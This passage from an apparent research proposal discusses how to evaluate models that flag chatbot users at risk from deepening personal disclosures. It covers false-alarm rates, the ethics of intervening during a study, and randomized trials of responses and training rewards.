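The most important comparison is among people whose disclosures are equally deep. Suppose all 1,000 users had reached D4, 100 of them were harmed, and the static model had to flag 533 users to find 80 of those 100. If adding context reduced the number flagged to 267, it would spare 266 people a false alarm without missing any more of the harmed users. If trajectory and pace made no difference, there would be little reason to track users' disclosures over months. If none of the models did better than the starting questionnaire, companies should ask people how they are doing instead of scoring their disclosures.

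Anyone in immediate danger would need help during the study, even if that affected the data. The researchers would have to record who got help, because help that prevented harm could make a correct warning look like a false alarm.

Accurate predictions would justify using the measures as warnings, but would not show that responding to those warnings helps users. To test that, researchers could randomly assign flagged users who were not in crisis to get either a graduated response or the chatbot's ordinary replies, then compare how they were doing months later. Testing a training reward would take another trial, with people randomly assigned to chatbots trained in different ways. A reward for reply quality would succeed if people who confided in the chatbot trained with it ended up better off than those who confided in the others, even if they confided less.
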